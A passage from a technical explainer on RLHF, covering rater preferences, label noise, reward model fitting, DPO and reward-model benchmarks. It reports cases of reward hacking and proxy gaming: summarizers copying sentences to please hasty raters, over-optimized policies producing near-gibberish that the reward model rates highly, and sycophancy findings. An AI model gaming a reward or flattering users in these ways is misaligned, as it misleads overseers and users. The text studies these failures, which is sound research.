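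Raters also preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written. Accuracy doesn't explain this preference, because the researchers generally found the human summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. Some were poor, though, such as one Reddit user's summary of a long tribute to a musician, "Emma music gud yes very love magic". OpenAI's post about the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), suggests that raters wanted to work quickly and could do so by picking whichever summary copied. Nobody measured how many raters did this, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

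Either way, the policy learned the raters' preferences, which differed from what the researchers wanted. The final test alone couldn't expose the problem because it used the same pool of raters as the training, which Ziegler and colleagues call "perilous". They noticed the copying by reading the summaries and counting repeated sentences.

GPT-2 copied less when the researchers trained it on human-written summaries before training it on comparisons. Only 6% of its TL;DR sentences and 30% of its news sentences were copies. This version was much less accurate than the copier, though, and raters preferred the copier 80% to 20% on TL;DR and 74% to 26% on news.

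*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) was a similar project that a separate group published at about the same time. It used existing ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Five crowdworkers had scored each summary on a three-point scale. At the time, developers usually trained summarizers on ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Böhm and colleagues found that ROUGE was bad at telling good summaries of the same article from mediocre ones. Its rank correlation with human ratings was below 0.3, against about 0.5 for their reward model, which didn't need a human-written summary. The reward model did slightly better when trained to predict which of two summaries had the higher rating than when trained to predict the ratings themselves.

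They then used the learned reward to train two summarizers. In a test on 20 articles, readers gave one of them an average of 2.20 out of 3, compared with 1.75 for the same system trained on ROUGE. The tests were small, but they suggest that learning a reward from people works better than optimizing a formula. The summarizers were unlikely to produce gibberish because reinforcement learning affected only which sentences they selected from the article. In one system, a separately trained network then rephrased the selected sentences.

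### Online labels and a sign error

Labels on the starting policy's outputs may not help once the policy changes. This problem had ruined the offline Pong runs, and it was also a risk when training on text. For the main summarization runs, Ziegler and colleagues therefore collected labels throughout training and refitted the reward model 19 times. They compared the resulting policy with one trained using 60,000 labels, all on summaries by the untuned GPT-2.

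Online collection won on TL;DR, by 71% to 29% according to the paper's introduction but 64% to 36% according to its table of results. On news the margin was 65% to 35%. The researchers warn that training runs varied a lot and that repeating them with human raters was expensive. In the same table, a TL;DR model trained on 60,000 labels lost 60% to 40% to one trained on 30,000, so a gap of this size could be partly luck. Still, the contrast with the style tasks makes sense, because a small change of style leaves the policy near the outputs that people rated, while going from paraphrasing to copying whole sentences moves it much further away.

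Online collection was also difficult to run. Scale AI, which managed the raters, had to return labels within about 30 minutes. By the time Scale identified a careless rater, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. A bug in any part of the system could stop everything. The researchers concluded that they should instead label a large batch, train the reward model on it, train the policy with the reward model frozen, and then repeat the process with the new policy's outputs. The labels would be somewhat less current, but there would be time to check them.

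A change to the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to produce the text that the reward model scored lowest. This would normally have led to incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the policy kept writing fluent English. The instructions told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy soon wrote only that, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

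The raters had followed their instructions, and the reward model had learned from their labels which outputs to score low. With the sign reversed, training pushed the language model toward those outputs. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving every rater a way to halt training, like the cord that workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull when they see a defect.

### Better raters and larger models

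The next project kept the algorithm but changed how the researchers worked with raters. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and collected labels in batches. OpenAI's post about the work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, emphasizes that the researchers closely monitored how often raters agreed with them and gave frequent feedback. By the end, raters agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another.

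The main dataset contained 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, only slightly more than the 60,000 labels used in 2019. Each comparison covered two summaries instead of four, so the amount of feedback can't explain much of the improvement. The models were larger, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They also started from versions already trained on human-written summaries, and the KL penalty measured their distance from those versions.

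Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only on human-written summaries. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the rate was about 70%, or about 65% after correcting for its longer summaries. These rates are much lower than the copier's 96%, but they are better evidence of quality because the raters' judgments now matched the researchers' much more closely. Stiennon and colleagues changed the raters' training, the model size and the starting point at once, so the comparison with 2019 doesn't isolate the effect of each change.

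The models, trained on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, also worked on news articles. Without further training, the larger one summarized CNN and *Daily Mail* articles nearly as well as a model of the same size trained on human-written summaries of those articles, even though its summaries were much shorter. This is encouraging for a team with few labels, because the model had learned something about summaries in general from the Reddit comparisons. It is still a modest test of generalization, since only the source text changed and not the task.

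### What later developers inherited

Later chatbot developers followed the same sequence. They trained a model on examples written by people, fit a reward model to comparisons of its outputs, then optimized against the reward model with a KL penalty. Collecting comparisons in batches also became common. The language work required far more computing and labeling than Atari had. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, and labeling took thousands of hours.

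Neither project established how strong the KL penalty should be. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early reward model, each with a weaker penalty so that it could move further from its starting point, and asked people to judge the results. The summaries improved at first, then got worse while the reward model kept predicting improvement. Eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The most heavily optimized summaries were barely English and repeated the same odd phrases from post to post.

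The penalty delayed this failure, but researchers could not use it to predict where the failure would begin. Raters had to judge summaries from each policy to find where quality peaked, and the result applied only to that reward model and task.

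## Deciding what to ask people, and how noisy their answers are

The summarization projects showed that the results depend heavily on the raters, so a team buying 20,000 comparisons has to decide what to ask them and how much to trust their answers.

### Forms of question

Developers often collect demonstrations as well as judgments. OpenAI's training data for InstructGPT, a 2022 model that follows written instructions, included demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for 33,000. A demonstration contains far more information than a choice between responses, but it shows only one good response and little about which mistakes are worst.

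A choice between two outputs gives at most one bit, and a choice among four gives at most two. Showing four at once can also take less time per bit, because the rater reads the prompt only once. If a prompt takes 60 seconds to read and each response takes 20, a choice between two takes 100 seconds and a choice among four takes 140, so the minimum time per bit falls from 100 seconds to 70. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine responses per prompt. Ranking nine settles 36 pairs but gives at most 18.5 bits, because many of the pairs can be inferred from others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

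A score from 1 to 10 can carry up to 3.3 bits, and Ziegler and colleagues tried such scores before switching to choices. Good raters often used the scale differently, so the researchers had to rescale the scores. When most scores fell on a few values, such as 7 and 8, careless raters could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. The scores also drifted during training as raters got used to the changing policy.

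In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) had some crowdworkers give numbers and others compare pairs on seven tasks, with 100 workers for each task. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons. Direct comparisons were faster and had fewer errors in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, workers who compared were wrong 17% of the time and took 84 seconds, while workers who gave numbers were wrong 46% of the time and took 305 seconds. For advertising taglines, where the researchers counted disagreements as errors, the error rates were close, at 29% for comparisons and 31% for numbers. Scores can still be the better choice if they are accurate enough, since each one holds more information. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers.

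Whether people rate outputs separately or compare them can also change which output wins. In one example from *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), raters comparing two responses favored one for its density and found the other dull, but separate ratings of the same responses did not match that ranking. The paper attributes such conflicts to systematic differences in how people judge under each format. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters scored two responses for helpfulness and then compared them. When the scores were equal, raters still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases.

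Those raters also said how strong their preference was, on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better". Giving strong preferences more weight in training raised a reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test, from 91.5 to 92.7. Strength is hard to compare between groups of raters, though. In a later dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), raters from one labeling company mostly gave firm verdicts and raters from another mostly gave hedged ones. The companies may have trained their raters differently, or the second group may have had easier prompts.

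In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers judged legal work that an AI model had been instructed to write at three levels of quality. Scoring one document against a list of written criteria took a median of 4.73 minutes, while comparing two documents took 1.92. The lawyers preferred the document from the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons, but their scores put the two in the right order only 54.2% of the time. On about three-quarters of individual criteria, documents from different levels got the same mark.

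Criteria show why an output lost, and people can apply them consistently. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, human raters gave the same pass-or-fail verdict on a criterion 99.8% of the time. But the lawyers' results show that a list of criteria can miss much of what makes one document better than another.

### How often raters agree

Agreement is much lower when people judge whole outputs. Two recent projects in the table used experts. *GDPval* (2025) is a benchmark of professional work, and *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) collected comparisons of AI-written research reports. The last column rescales all the results so that 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. Except for *MKA*, this scale assumes that guesses would match 25% of the time with four options and 50%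 with two.

| Project | Question | Who agreed | Agreement | Above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four: sentiment; summaries | Two researchers | 62%; 61% | 0.49; 0.48 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Same | Researcher and hired rater | 44%; 38% | 0.25; 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Same | Two hired raters | 38%; 46% | 0.17; 0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two summaries | Two hired raters | 72% | 0.44 |
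| InstructGPT, 2022 | Better of two responses | Two hired raters | 73% | 0.45 |
| Anthropic's chat assistant, 2022 | Better of two responses | Researcher and crowdworker | 63% | 0.26 |
| *GDPval* | Better piece of professional work | Two experts | 71% | 0.42 |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Better of two reports | Two experts | 71% | 0.43 |
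| Yang and colleagues | Better of two legal documents | A lawyer and the majority of the others | 66% | 0.32 |
| *MKA* | Pass or fail on one criterion | Human raters | 99.8% | 0.996 |

The figures for Ziegler and colleagues come from their appendix, which lists 38% and 46% as the agreement between two hired raters. Their main text gives the same percentages as the agreement between researchers and hired raters.

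Agreement on whole outputs was no higher in 2025 and 2026 than in 2020, even though experts had replaced crowds and *GDPval*'s graders spent over an hour on each comparison. The tasks had become harder, so the experts may still have been better judges. Difficulty strongly affects agreement. Researchers on Stiennon and colleagues' project agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest. They agreed on about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons with each other.

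HelpSteer3-Preference reports much higher agreement, 0.890, on a similar scale that penalizes large disagreements more. This figure isn't comparable with those in the table because the researchers filtered the labels first. They had three to five people label each pair, kept the three most similar labels, and dropped pairs on which even those differed widely. In the earlier HelpSteer2 data, such filtering raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.878. It would raise agreement even among random labels.

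People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. These figures are rough because they come from 75 comparisons, but they suggest that careful hiring can't remove all the noise.

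### From agreement to error rate

Agreement between two raters can be turned into an estimate of how often each is wrong. Suppose one output in every pair really is better, and each rater independently picks the worse one with probability *e*. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate *a* is

$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

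Agreement of 72% implies that each rater is wrong about 17% of the time, and 63% implies about 25%. Both error rates are well above what Christiano and colleagues assumed. They modeled a tenth of answers as random, which implies an error rate of 5%.

The error rate limits how much a label can reveal. If a rater errs at random with the same probability on every pair, one label carries at most

$$1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

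bits. At an error rate of 25% this is 0.19 bits, so the team's 20,000 labels carry under 3,800 bits, less than a fifth of what perfect labels could carry. Cutting the error rate to 17% would raise the total to about 6,900 bits, nearly as good as doubling the label budget.

The estimate of *e* assumes that raters make mistakes independently and that all pairs are equally hard. If raters tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often and look more accurate than they are. Differences in difficulty also distort the estimate. Suppose half the pairs are obvious and the other half are coin flips. Raters would agree 75% of the time, which implies an error rate of 15%, but the true average would be 25%. If the team could tell which pairs were obvious, the labels would still provide more information on average than the 0.19 bits each that a 25% error rate implies, because the labels on the obvious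 pairs would have no errors.

Stiennon and colleagues' data allows a rough check of whether errors are independent. If raters were wrong 17% of the time and researchers 16%, with independent errors, a single rater should agree with a researcher about 72% of the time, and a majority vote of three raters about 79%. The actual figures were 72% and 77%, so most of the disagreement behaved like independent noise. The check can't detect mistakes that raters and researchers had in common.

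### Errors that more labels do not remove

If raters make random errors 25% of the time, a majority vote of nine is wrong only about 5% of the time. But suppose that on a tenth of the pairs, the worse answer is longer and every rater prefers it for that reason. Even a vote of 900 raters would get all of those pairs wrong, and their high agreement would make the data look reliable.

Yang and colleagues' higher-quality documents were usually longer. To measure how much length could matter, they rewrote the lower-quality documents to be longer than the better ones and had lawyers judge 300 new comparisons. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for better documents. Without that part, comparisons would have favored the better document only about 56% of the time, close to the 54% for written criteria. Some of the effect may be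 legitimate, since careful legal analysis often takes more words.

Raters can also reward answers for agreeing with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views, and sometimes preferred a convincing response that endorsed a mistake over a correct one. Raters can also favor answers that only look well supported. Anthropic told its crowdworkers in 2022 that lying isn't helpful, but they often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, presumably because few of them clicked the links.

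A different kind of question can help with some of these errors. Stiennon and colleagues had raters write down what each summary meant to them before seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking raters to describe a problem with a summary or correct it. Two people who disagree about which problem is worse may still accept that both are real.

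### Disagreement between groups

Disagreement between raters isn't always error, because people can want different things. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) separate real differences in values from the answers people give when they have no opinion, make up a preference on the spot, or understand the question differently. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Developers can fix that kind of misunderstanding by rewriting the question, but rewriting won't settle a conflict of values.

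A single reward number doesn't distinguish disagreement between raters from inconsistency in each rater's answers. Suppose 60% of raters firmly prefer answer A and 40% firmly prefer B. The Bradley–Terry model fits this with a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The difference would be the same if every rater were undecided and picked A 60% of the time. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases, because firm raters would repeat their answers.

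Training then makes the majority's advantage much larger. Ziegler and colleagues used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1 for news summaries. With that coefficient, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of A over B by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the starting model wrote A and B equally often, the trained one would write A about 98% of the time, even though 40% of people wanted B.

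With three answers, the votes may not fit a single scale. Suppose a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same reward, so it predicts an even split on every pair. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* connects such difficulties to Arrow's impossibility theorem, the result that no voting rule can combine individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few basic fairness standards.

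Who rates the responses affects what the model learns to do. Roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of Anthropic's 2022 data. None of the 21 raters who answered a survey for Stiennon and colleagues was over 60. HelpSteer3-Preference drew on more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, but averaging their labels into one score still lets the majority decide.

### Spending a fixed budget

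If errors are random, the team usually learns more by labeling new pairs than by relabeling old ones. At a 25% error rate, 20,000 single labels carry up to about 3,770 bits. Three labels on each of 6,667 pairs carry about 2,980 bits, or 2,500 if the team keeps only the majority choice. The reward model can average out noise across similar pairs, so each pair doesn't need several labels. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair so they could get through more comparisons. But they drew 10% to 20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool, because agreement can't be measured without repeats.

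Whether experts are worth their price depends on the kind of error the crowd makes. A perfect label carries 5.3 times as much information as one with a 25% random error rate. If a crowd label costs $1, an expert label is therefore worth at most $5.30, as long as random error is the only problem. Yang and colleagues valued their lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, which comes to $4 or $32 for a typical comparison. By this calculation, a $4 label might be worth buying, but a $32 label would not be. The calculation doesn't apply when a crowd can't recognize a bad legal argument, because more crowd labels would only repeat the mistake.

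Better data can make a reward model much more accurate. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that reward models built on Llama-3-70B scored above 80% on a hard set of chat comparisons when trained on HelpSteer2, but no higher than 60% when trained on Anthropic's 2022 data. The datasets also differed in their prompts and responses, so rater quality explains only part of the gap.

Filtering out suspect labels is less clearly useful. Stiennon and colleagues found that it generally made their reward models less accurate. Labels that raters were unsure about helped less than confident ones but were still worth including, and dropping the raters who agreed least with others didn't help. HelpSteer2's method would also use up much of a small budget. At four labels per pair, 20,000 labels would cover 5,000 pairs, and removing disputed and evenly split pairs at HelpSteer2's rates would leave about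 3,500.

Filtering raters can also change whose views the data represents. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from a dataset about harmful content, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and the average rating moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters had answered at random around the same average as everyone else, removing them should have barely shifted the average. They may have been careless in a consistent direction or held different views. Clear-cut test questions let a team remove careless raters without removing people for disagreeing with the majority.

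## Fitting a reward model and testing it before use

Once the hypothetical team has its 20,000 comparisons, it can fit a reward model. Much of the standard procedure comes from the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022).

### The standard recipe

1. Take a language model that already answers prompts and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, usually computed at the final token of the response.
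2. Score both responses in each comparison, and adjust the network to raise the chosen response's score relative to the other's.
3. Stop after about one pass through the data.
4. Shift all the scores so that a reference set of responses averages zero.
5. Test the network on comparisons kept out of training.

The second step minimizes a loss. If the chosen response has reward *r*ᶜ and the rejected one *r*ʳ, the loss for the pair is

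$$\ell = -\log P = \log\left(1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}\right)$$

where *P* is the Bradley–Terry chance of the choice that the rater made. Its slopes are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r_c} = -(1-P), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r_r} = 1-P$$

In the South African example the rewards were 2 and 1, so *P* is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Training pushes the Ramaphosa answer's score up and the Zuma answer's score down, with a gradient of size 0.27 on each. If the rater had picked the Zuma answer, the loss would be 1.31 and the gradient 0.73. When the model already scores the better answer 3 points higher, a correct label produces a gradient of only 0.05 but a mistaken one produces 0.95, so raters' careless mistakes on easy comparisons affect the model most.

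InstructGPT's rankings gave up to 36 pairs of responses per prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, because each response appeared in as many as eight pairs. They fixed this by grouping all the pairs from one prompt, so the network processed each response only once. They also averaged the loss over each prompt's pairs. Lambert notes that prompts with more responses would otherwise dominate training.

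Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so the scores can settle around any level. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that responses written by their labelers had an average score of zero. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, because it took less compute and the largest reward models could be unstable to train. They also split the data by user, so that no user's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets.

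According to Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, the most common practice is to train for only one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting. But a second pass can also produce good reward models. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models and tested them on a new benchmark, where the usual task is to pick the one good response out of four. Eight of the 18 best models had gone through the data twice. A team with few labels can try a second pass and keep it if results on held-out comparisons improve.

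### How a few thousand labels can be enough

A pretrained model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features, that captures much of the text's meaning. In LLaMA 7B, for example, the list has 4,096 entries. The simplest reward model multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting those weights is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. The team would have about five labels per weight, a reasonable number for a regression. In practice, developers train the whole network, but training starts from features that are already useful.

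Labels can't easily supply knowledge that the starting model lacks. In Malik and colleagues' tests, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, which is strong at mathematics, judged mathematics better than reward models built on a version of Llama 3.1 ten times as large. A reward model also needs enough labels. Those that Gao and colleagues trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

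Some researchers have tried to use more unlabeled text to train reward models. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) split passages of mathematical web text in two. For each first half, they treated the real second half as the chosen response and the second halves of other passages in the same batch as rejected ones. A batch of 32 passages gives 992 comparisons without human labeling.

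After 11 million tokens of this training, the networks scored up to 7.7 points higher on RewardBench 2 than before training, and up to 16.1 points higher on mathematics. These are the best gains at any point during training, so they somewhat overstate the improvement. Most of the benefit depended on cutting passages mid-sentence. When the researchers cut only between sentences, the average gain was 0.8 points, probably because the wrong continuations then came from unrelated passages and were too easy to reject.

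Fan and colleagues' best model scored 57.0. The top score in Malik and colleagues' table is 84.1, from an 8-billion-parameter model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 family (2025), whose developers instead assembled a very large set of human and AI preferences. A reward model can apparently learn from web text which continuation makes sense, but it is less likely to learn what a particular group of users wants when two sensible answers differ. The team should save its human labels for those cases.

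*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a third approach, called POLAR. The reward model first learns to tell the outputs of different policies apart, which requires no judgment of quality, and then learns from preferences. The researchers compared POLAR with five existing reward models, including a 72-billion-parameter model from WorldPM, a 2025 project to train on preferences at large scale. They report that POLAR generalizes better to unfamiliar kinds of data.

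### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which reweights the starting model's responses by their rewards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

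where π is the policy, ρ the starting model and *Z* the factor that makes the policy's probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute *Z* in practice, because it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves only probabilities that the two language models can compute:

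$$\ell = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\rho(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\rho(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, *y*ᶜ the chosen response and *y*ʳ the rejected one. Training makes chosen responses more probable and rejected ones less so, and gives the most weight to pairs the policy currently ranks wrongly.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has doubled the chosen response's probability and halved the rejected one's. The difference in implied reward is only 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that the rater prefers the chosen response. To reach 73%, the ratio of the two probabilities has to grow about 22,000-fold. If both responses are 200 tokens long, that takes an average change of only about 2.5% in each token's probability.

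DPO is much simpler to run than reinforcement learning, since the policy doesn't generate anything during training. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning on sentiment, summarization and dialogue. Malik and colleagues later found a similar result with Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model. Its average score over nine tasks rose from 54.1 before preference training to 60.3 after DPO. Reinforcement learning with most decent reward models reached about the same score, and the best run did better.

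DPO loses the amortization. Each label affects the policy only through the two responses in its pair, and the policy never gets a score for anything new it writes. The invented team would not be scoring 2 million outputs, and it would have no separate scorer to inspect before training or to use for best-of-n. The trained policy does imply a reward for any response, but *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which such implied rewards usually generalized worse than separate reward models.

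### Held-out accuracy and calibration

The usual first test is to count how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response that a labeler chose. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the held-out labelers, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on. The small drop suggests that the reward models had learned more than the preferences of particular people.

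An accuracy of 72% is better than it looks, because the labels are noisy. The agreement rate among InstructGPT's labelers implies that each was wrong about 16% of the time, if their errors were independent, so even a perfect reward model would match only about 84% of the labels. By the same reasoning, a reward model that matches 72.4% of the labels picks the truly better response about 83% of the time, which makes it roughly as accurate as one labeler.

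The estimate fails if labelers share mistakes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) raises a related problem with judging a reward model by the policy it produces. Human approval is used for both training and testing, so both tend to fail in the same places. For example, a reward model that has learned to favor broken web links will do well on a test set if the raters never clicked the links.

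Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the model's confidence is justified. A reward model is well calibrated if its predicted chances match how often raters choose the higher-scoring response, so that raters choose it about 73% of the time when the model gives it a 73% chance. To check this, the team can group held-out pairs by predicted chance and count how often raters chose the higher-scoring response in each group. If raters agree with only 75% of the predictions made at 90%, the model is overconfident in that group. Halving all its rewards would lower those predictions to 75% without changing any rankings.

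The correction matters once optimization begins. Rewards appear in the formula for the best policy only as *r*/β, so rewards twice as large as they should be have the same effect as halving the KL penalty. To counter exaggerated scores, Fan and colleagues added a penalty on the squares of the scores to keep them near zero. Without it, their reward model was most accurate when choosing among a few solutions to grade-school math problems. As the number of solutions grew, its accuracy fell, eventually below that of random selection. With the penalty, accuracy rose with the number of solutions and then leveled off.

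### Public benchmarks

A team's own test set measures how well a reward model predicts the team's raters. Public benchmarks let the team compare the model with others and test skills that the team's labels may not cover. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. About 70% are unpublished prompts from real users, so models are less likely to have trained on them. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Precise instructions, such as answering without the letter *u*, were the hardest area, and the top model got only 66% right.

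The questions with several correct answers test something close to calibration. If the question is to name a color of the rainbow, the reward model should score every correct color above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. A reward model that strongly preferred "red" to "green" would train a policy to say "red" every time. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses RewardBench 2 to test AI judges but leaves these questions out because they don't fit its format of one right answer out of four.

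Malik and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark predicts how well reward models perform in use. They had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses to each prompt in seven sets of tasks. The models' benchmark scores correlated with the quality of their choices at 0.87. A team that plans to use best-of-n can therefore rely on the benchmark to shortlist reward models.

The benchmark was much less informative about reinforcement learning. In training runs with 17 reward models, it identified the worst ones, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring models did badly because their developers had built them on a different version of Llama from the one used for the policy. The researchers advise applying a top reward model's recipe to one's own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

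Benchmarks also become less useful over time. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse policies after training. The versions of POLAR with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters did about equally well on a preference benchmark but not in reinforcement learning.

### Why an accurate reward model can produce a poor policy

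Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of labels flipped. They treated each in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, then measured how much of the possible improvement each proxy delivered. More accurate proxies generally gave better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But policies trained on equally accurate proxies could differ a lot.

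One reason is that accuracy averages over many outputs, while an optimizer selects the highest scores. Suppose a policy's ordinary responses score around 0, and one response in a thousand is worthless but scores 1. A test set of 2,000 comparisons would contain about four of these, too few to noticeably change the accuracy. Best-of-16 sampling would select one on 1.6% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 on 63%. With Ziegler and colleagues' KL coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy under this reward would produce worthless responses 96% of the time. Neither a small average error nor a larger test set drawn from the starting policy rules this out. An ensemble of reward models can expose some of these errors if its members score those responses differently.

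Another reason is that accuracy depends only on ranking. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. If a reward model gives 0.51 to the better of two likely responses and 0.50 to the worse, it ranks them correctly but gives the policy almost no push toward the better one. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this spread as the variance of the rewards across a policy's own responses to a prompt. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as

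$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the minimum time ten times as long. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant increases the variance, but it won't help if most of the spread is among responses that the policy almost never writes.

To test the idea, Razin and colleagues used a large reward model as the gold reward and made a copy that ranked every response identically but with the scores squeezed together. They also trained five ordinary reward models, which correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses. On a common scale, the squeezed copy's scores had a variance of 0.11, and the ordinary models' scores had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. The perfectly accurate copy improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, an ordinary reward model even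 worked better than the gold reward.

Accuracy still matters. With longer training, the ordinary models' gains leveled off and could reverse. Variance and accuracy together predicted the early gain in gold reward better than either did alone, with a correlation of 0.94. That figure comes from only six reward models, one of them deliberately distorted. For best-of-n, variance doesn't matter, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

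Spread also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model depended on the starting model. They also found that reward models did badly if they were accurate on other models' responses but not on the policy's own. Wen and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from drawing test responses from the model they were optimizing, but the other models they drew from were of similar size, so the responses may not have differed much.

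An experiment by Sun and colleagues shows how much can depend on the reward model. They treated a 340-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge and had it label responses to 120,000 prompts. They trained one set of policies on those labels with DPO, a second on new responses scored by a reward model fitted to the same labels, and a third on new responses scored by the judge itself. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting model's.

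| Training method | 8-billion-parameter policy | 70-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the judge's labels | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| New responses, scored by the learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| New responses, scored by the judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |

Policies trained with the learned reward model barely improved on the starting model's 50%. The reward model's scores kept rising during training while the judge's fell. The judge is an unrealistic alternative, since a team training on human preferences has no perfect scorer. The comparison with DPO is more relevant because DPO used the same labels and produced much better policies.

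The researchers did not optimize how they fit the reward model, and Malik and colleagues' results suggest that more careful fitting might produce a better one. The choice of pairs may also have made the reward model worse. Each pair matched the best of several responses with a random other one, which provides few examples of how to rank good responses against each other. Wen and colleagues found that for reinforcement learning, the most informative test pairs matched high-ranking responses with middling ones.

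### Checks before optimizing

The invented team can run these checks for less than $3,000, if it sets aside 2,000 of its comparisons and buys a few hundred more:

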